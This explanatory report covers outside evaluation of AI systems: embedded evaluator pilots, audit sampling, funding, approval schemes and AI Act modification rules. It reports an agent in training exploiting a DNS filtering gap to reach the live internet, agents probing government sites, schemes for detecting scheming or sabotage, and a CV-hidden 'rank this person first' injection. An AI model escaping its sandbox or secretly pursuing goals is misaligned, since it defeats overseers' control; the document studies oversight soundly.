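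Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If OpenAI directs the work, it counts as first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definitions.

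Several researchers told NPR that the programme was much weaker than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, who she says "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

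Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but agrees that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on AI. The accord is an easier standard to meet because, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, it lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

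The pilots are worthwhile even so, because evaluators should learn much more from six weeks with raw reasoning and past transcripts than from three days with a nearly finished model. But OpenAI still decides what the evaluators may examine, and favorable findings about one part would be little evidence about the rest.

### Why access is not enough

Even an evaluator with full access needs a method for drawing conclusions from what they see. The think tank Brookings makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Suppose a developer gives an evaluator 10 million transcripts of its agents at work, and the evaluator reads 3,000 at random and finds no sabotage. By the arithmetic used earlier for false matches, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage they would recognise. That still allows for nearly 10,000 such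 transcripts. If the developer chose the 3,000, the evaluator cannot use the result to estimate how many of the others contain sabotage.

A better plan might be to have software search all 10 million transcripts, and to test that software by planting known examples of sabotage. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what finding would contradict the developer's claim. An evaluator with modest access, a good question and a sound sample can produce stronger evidence than one who spends a month in the developer's office without a clear plan. But deep access does make it easier to discover that the evaluator was asking the wrong question.

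The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much about what employers do. Even an independent, accurate audit under that law could still do little for a rejected applicant.

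This criticism also applies to the embedded pilots, which concentrate on whether models deceive or sabotage. These are serious dangers, but a pilot that found no deception would not show a parent whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The practical answer is to have different evaluators for different harms, and to have someone other than the developer draw up the list of harms to test for.

### Secrecy, cost and delay

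Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets. On-site evaluators may see sensitive information by accident, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

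Secure hardware may eventually help too, by letting an evaluator run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

Another worry is that an evaluator will uncover misconduct and expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle publication, redactions and court orders. That makes the process more predictable but can't remove the risk entirely. Some risk should remain, because an evaluation that could never embarrass the company would be of little use to anyone outside it.

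The cost objection is weak for the largest developers, because a $1 million audit would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the European think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue that the EU should require external assessment of general-purpose models, as it does for syringes and boilers. They argue that one shared assessment would save money overall, because without it small companies that build on a model must either test it themselves or trust a supplier too powerful to negotiate with.

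Small model developers have a better case. Soder and Oueslati expect them to gain from a larger and cheaper market for outside expertise. Brundage and colleagues concede that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit. Both could be right at different times, since prices would fall only after the first companies had paid the higher ones. Public grants, which Soder and Oueslati also propose, could cover the extra expense until then.

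How much testing delays a release depends mainly on when the evaluators start. A team that first sees the model a week before launch will either hold up the release or do a poor job. If the team is already inside the company, it can test successive versions while developers finish the product, and it needs to delay the release only if it finds a problem. Engineers still have to spend time answering the team's questions, but standard contracts and a staff member who coordinates the work would reduce that burden.

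Soder and Oueslati would have exempted a company only if it found no qualified assessor after a four-week search. The final Code of Practice has a similar exemption, with a search of about the same length. It also exempts similarly safe models, and this exemption is much broader because it depends on the developer's own comparison rather than a shortage of evaluators.

### Who should pay

Philanthropists and the AI companies fund most of the private evaluators. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. If all its clients paid the same, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. An evaluator specialising in frontier developers could hardly meet either limit, because there are so few of them.

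Banning payments that depend on the result is necessary, but auditors may still favor a developer in the hope of future work. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, large customers and a regulator-run fund financed by a levy on the industry. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if an auditor understates the risk. However, they would care only about harms they had agreed to cover, and many are reluctant to cover AI at all.

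Some experimental evidence supports a central fund. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a new system for auditing industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. They found that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and that the plants went on to pollute less.

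The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than whether a model schemes, so rechecks would catch fewer mistakes in AI evaluations. But the result does suggest that developers should no longer choose or pay their evaluators. For the few systems whose pre-release tests the AI Office must arrange, the EU has removed the provider's choice of evaluator, but the provider still pays the notified body.

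The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or choose the outsiders who do. The clearinghouse could assign evaluators to companies, as in Gujarat. It would also be an attractive target for lobbying, so it would need public rules for assigning them.

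### Are there enough evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would have been at least 30 per cent of Apollo's staff at that time.

Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on how thorough the audits are. Apollo's pilot involves six people working for four months, or two person-years. If ten developers each released four models a year and every model needed a team like this, the total would be 80 person-years, which the field could just about supply. But Apollo is examining only one danger, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence. If each of these four areas needed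 its own team, the total would be 320 person-years, roughly the whole field's annual capacity. This supports their view that evaluators could soon provide the lower assurance levels widely, but not the highest levels for everyone.

Demand for testing is likely to grow faster than the supply of experienced testers. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and annual audits become compulsory in Illinois in 2028. Large accounting and security firms could fill the gap quickly by hiring, and AI can do more of the routine work. But these firms may sell quick audits that satisfy the law and find very little. Accreditation would help only if the accrediting body rechecked some audits itself and withdrew approval from firms that missed obvious problems.

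## Is market entry the right moment to test, and how long does a result hold?

Most product laws require a test shortly before the product goes on sale. That timing suits AI poorly because a model can cause problems inside its developer's company months before any customer sees it, and a product that passed in January may run on a different model by April.

### The case for a gate before sale

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid form of a medicine for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether the liquid was poisonous, and the company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the FDA had collected the remaining stock. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024),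 which proposes a similar rule for the most capable AI models, starts with this case.

Court-ordered compensation can't undo a death, and it works even less well for many AI products. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant will probably never find out, and no developer could cover the damage from an epidemic that its model helped someone start. *Certified Safe* adds that developers have too little reason to prevent the largest risks, because those risks fall on whole populations while developers and users get most of the rewards.

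Requiring a product to pass a test before launch also gives the developer a reason to fix faults, because every week of delay costs money and a repair ends the delay. After launch, the repair itself costs money because customers already depend on the product. The requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows far more about the product than a regulator does. After the sale, a regulator usually has to show that the product is unsafe. The cost of delay can also tempt a developer to hide a bad result, as Volkswagen did, so someone needs to be able to check what the developer submits.

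### An approval scheme modelled on aircraft and drugs

Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need a federal regulator's permission to train or release any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The assessment would cover the model, not the products that other companies build on it.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
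| Planning | Reports how much computing power it will use | Whether the scheme applies |
| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities at several points in training, and sets out safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model against the predictions and plans the final tests | What the model must satisfy before release |
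| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement | Whether and how the developer may release the model |
| After release | Keeps evaluating the model and reports incidents | Whether the permission continues |

Most of this comes from how the FAA certifies new aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for each design, many of them very exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI regulator would likewise add conditions if it emerged during training that a model could use the web by itself. FAA pilots also fly some of the tests, and the AI regulator would similarly rerun a sample of the developer's experiments, ideally without revealing which ones.

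Like drug regulators, the proposed AI regulator would have wide powers of inspection and would keep reviewing products after approving them. Drug companies have to wait for permission between phases of a trial, which can add years. The AI regulator would save time by agreeing on the final tests while the model was still training.

The predictions are probably the most useful part of the scheme, because they could allow the regulator to stop a training run early, which no test of a finished product can do. The regulator could do this, for example, if a model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was likely to improve a good deal more.

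The proposal rates its own difficulties as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". Writing a complete list of requirements is a deep one, and so is finding an experiment to show that a system meets each requirement. A requirement for ten minutes of light is easy to specify and measure, but nobody has an equally exact one for "does not help a novice to make a weapon". The computing threshold is another deep problem, because developers learn to get better performance from less computing power. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

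*Certified Safe* supports the aircraft model by pointing out that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out both Boeing 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated those flights, even though the FAA had certified the design. Flying is still remarkably safe, but the record of American airlines overstates how well FAA certification works, since the aircraft it covers fly all over the world.

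### The gate may come too late

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. A developer gains a great deal by using its best model to speed up its own research, and may prefer not to show competitors what it has. Some models might therefore never go on sale, and a test at market entry would miss them.

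The paper concentrates on two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could help to build its successors and obtain computing resources without anyone noticing. A company could also acquire great economic or political power before governments knew what its models could do. Stix and colleagues want developers to test a model for scheming before their own staff use it, limit who has access, set up a board to supervise internal use, and share details of the model's abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies. Most of the contributors work for Apollo Research, which sells and carries out tests for scheming, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on who does the testing.

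Problems can arise during training, before a system reaches the market. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on search tasks and redirecting its internet traffic to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October.

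OpenAI wrote that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second appears to have held. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). That was faster than OpenAI's rules required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, after an earlier pause in August, the company had set a 30-minute limit for raising an alert and required staff to pause the run if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

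A pre-market test could not have prevented the incident that led OpenAI to pause work, because there was no finished product to test. A ban on sales would have had no effect either. 北京商报 reports that the pause covered only internal work, so ChatGPT customers noticed nothing. The incident was fairly minor and OpenAI handled it quickly, but the company decided for itself whether to stop, for how long, and when the repair was good enough. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second such pause in three months.

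OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now takes place offline and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

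Under these rules, release is still the main checkpoint for many models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability. Only models at the higher "Critical" level also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. A model at the "High" level could therefore work on the company's own code for months before the safeguards are required.

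OpenAI has also proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reach an agreed level of ability, starting with how well people can monitor the model. It reasons that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check, the parts a regulator would need most.

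### The gate may also come too early

A test result can go out of date even if the product doesn't change. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers published the technique in 2022, it immediately improved the performance of every sufficiently capable model, without any change to the models' weights. Any earlier estimate of what those models could do was now too low.

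The people who use a product can change as well. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. It performs well in testing and is certified. Then a respiratory disease breaks out that mostly affects older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the test data.

In this example, the provider retrains the tool overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce age bias, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes without the provider's supervision. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. The provider, which has sold licences to twelve institutions in the same country, insists that this is still the certified tool, but many of the doctors disagree. These doctors would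 have learned very little from a test done just before the sale.

### What the rules count as a new product

Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new one, even if only existing customers will use the modified system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

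Ferrario proposes a clearer test of whether an updated system is still the same one. Its function, the commitments made for it on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the degree to which it meets them must all stay the same. By this test the triage tool became a new system, unless the provider had planned for the changes. But taken literally, the test would also count a tool as new if it became more accurate. Ferrario's advice to state the intended purpose in precise, testable terms is easier to apply. For example, "assigns adults on arrival to one of two priority levels" is better than "supports emergency care", which would cover almost any change.

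Article 44 also limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in a regulated product and four for a stand-alone system, though the body can extend it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Four years is a long time for AI, so the duty to reassess modified systems will matter much more than the expiry date. Recruitment software and most other stand-alone systems have no certificate to expire, because their providers carry out the assessment themselves.

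American law lets the maker of a medical device ask the FDA to approve the device and future changes to it together. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a skin-cancer app might plan to retrain it on photos from new phones, and promise to release an update only if it still finds at least 90 per cent of melanomas in a fresh set of test photos. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that meet these conditions without a new application, but it would need one for a change outside the plan, such as diagnosing a second disease.

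This is a sensible compromise, since the regulator reviews the test instead of every update. It works best for small, predictable changes. The FDA's guidance asks for specific modifications that the maker can verify, so a plan to replace the model with an unspecified newer one would be unlikely to qualify.

### A hiring tool with a new language model

Suppose a company completes the assessment of software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants in January 2028. The software uses another company's language model. In April the developer withdraws that model, and the software company switches to a newer one. The software's purpose, interface and customers stay the same.

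The replacement changes the component that does the ranking, so the old results on accuracy and fairness say almost nothing about the new version. Other results carry over:

| Test in the January assessment | What to do in April |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a panel of experienced recruiters | Repeat in full |
| Errors by sex, age and ethnic origin | Repeat in full, with enough people in each group |
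| Same application submitted several times | Repeat in full, since the new model may be less consistent |
| Instructions hidden in a CV, such as "rank this person first" | Rerun the known attacks, then search for new ones |
| Whether recruiters notice planted mistakes | Repeat if the tool's explanations read differently |
| Logins, data storage and record-keeping | Check briefly that they work with the new model |

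The company can run both models on the same archived applications and compare them case by case. Suppose the old model disagreed with the panel on 180 of 2,000 applications and the new one disagrees on 160. Among the 200 applicants over 55, however, errors have risen from 18 to 38, because the new model corrected 10 of the old mistakes but made 30 new ones. If the two models were equally good for older applicants, a split at least that uneven would happen only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. The company should not release this version, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

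The company decides for itself whether the switch was a substantial modification. In this case the switch clearly affects compliance, unless the company can correct the fault. If the new model had performed at least as well as the old one in every group, the company could have argued that compliance was unaffected and just updated its documents. But it can't know which case applies until it has run most of the tests a new assessment would need. It would also carry out that assessment itself, so whether it runs the tests matters more than whether it calls the switch a substantial modification.

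A market surveillance authority could later disagree, but only if it learned about the switch. The provider of a certified biometric system must tell the notified body about such a change, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. If an employer replaced the model in its own copy of the hiring tool, and this was a substantial modification, the employer would become the provider and have to assess the tool.

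The company could have prepared for this in January by writing into its first assessment that it may replace the model if the new one passes a named set of tests. The Act's definition excludes changes that the provider planned for, but the explicit exemption in Article 43(4) covers systems that keep learning, so it is unclear whether a plan for an unknown model would be enough. Nobody outside the company would have approved the plan.

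The rule can also discourage improvements. If a hiring tool is exempt because it was on sale before December 2027, its provider may keep an old model longer than it should, since switching to a better one could end the exemption.

### What delay costs, and what monitoring can replace

Delaying a good product to test it also harms people, though nobody can identify them. If the gain in the Swedish breast cancer trial held elsewhere, a year's delay in introducing the software would mean that screening detected about 67 fewer cancers for every 1,000 women with the disease.

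Whether a test is worth the wait depends partly on what would happen without it. In a hypothetical example, testing takes three months, and a good product would prevent 20 serious injuries a month. One product in ten is dangerous and would cause 1,000 injuries before anyone withdrew it, and the test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. For each product tested, the test prevents an average of 80 injuries (0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000), while the delay allows 54 that good products would have prevented (0.9 × 60), so testing is worthwhile. If good monitoring would get a dangerous product withdrawn after 300 injuries, the test would prevent only 24, so testing would do more harm than good.

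Monitoring can replace some testing before sale when people can see the harm quickly and the company can stop it. Waymo, for example, could take its cars off the freeways as soon as it had to. Monitoring is a poor substitute when the harm is irreversible, as when a company has released model weights for anyone to download, or when the harm is hard to see. A 58-year-old job applicant who gets no interview can't tell whether the hiring software misjudged them, so only someone who compares results across many applicants will find the fault.

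Incident reporting has the same limitation. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of anti-discrimination law, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These reports help other customers and give testers new cases for their next test. But a provider that never compares age groups won't become aware of age discrimination.

For the most capable models, tests at set points during training also seem necessary, because neither a required test before sale nor monitoring of customers covers the months of internal use. They delay release less than a long examination at the end, since most of the testing can happen while training continues. However, outsiders can't easily confirm them. *Certified Safe* describes secret internal use as a deep problem even when a regulator watches the training, because a company could copy the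 model as soon as training ends. It suggests protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Evaluators working inside the company might also notice secret use.

Repeated tests burden small companies most. *Certified Safe* rates this problem as shallow, but its threshold would exclude nearly all of them. The AI Act's high-risk category depends on what a product does, so a firm with two engineers can fall into it. If a reassessment occupies both engineers for three weeks and they change the model four times a year, testing takes 12 weeks, almost a quarter of their time. A firm with 200 engineers would spend about 0.2 per cent of its time on the same work. The burden should shrink after the first round, because most of the work in many tests is setting them up. A small company that keeps its test cases and marking software can rerun them overnight when the model changes, then spend its time on new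 cases and on reading the failures.
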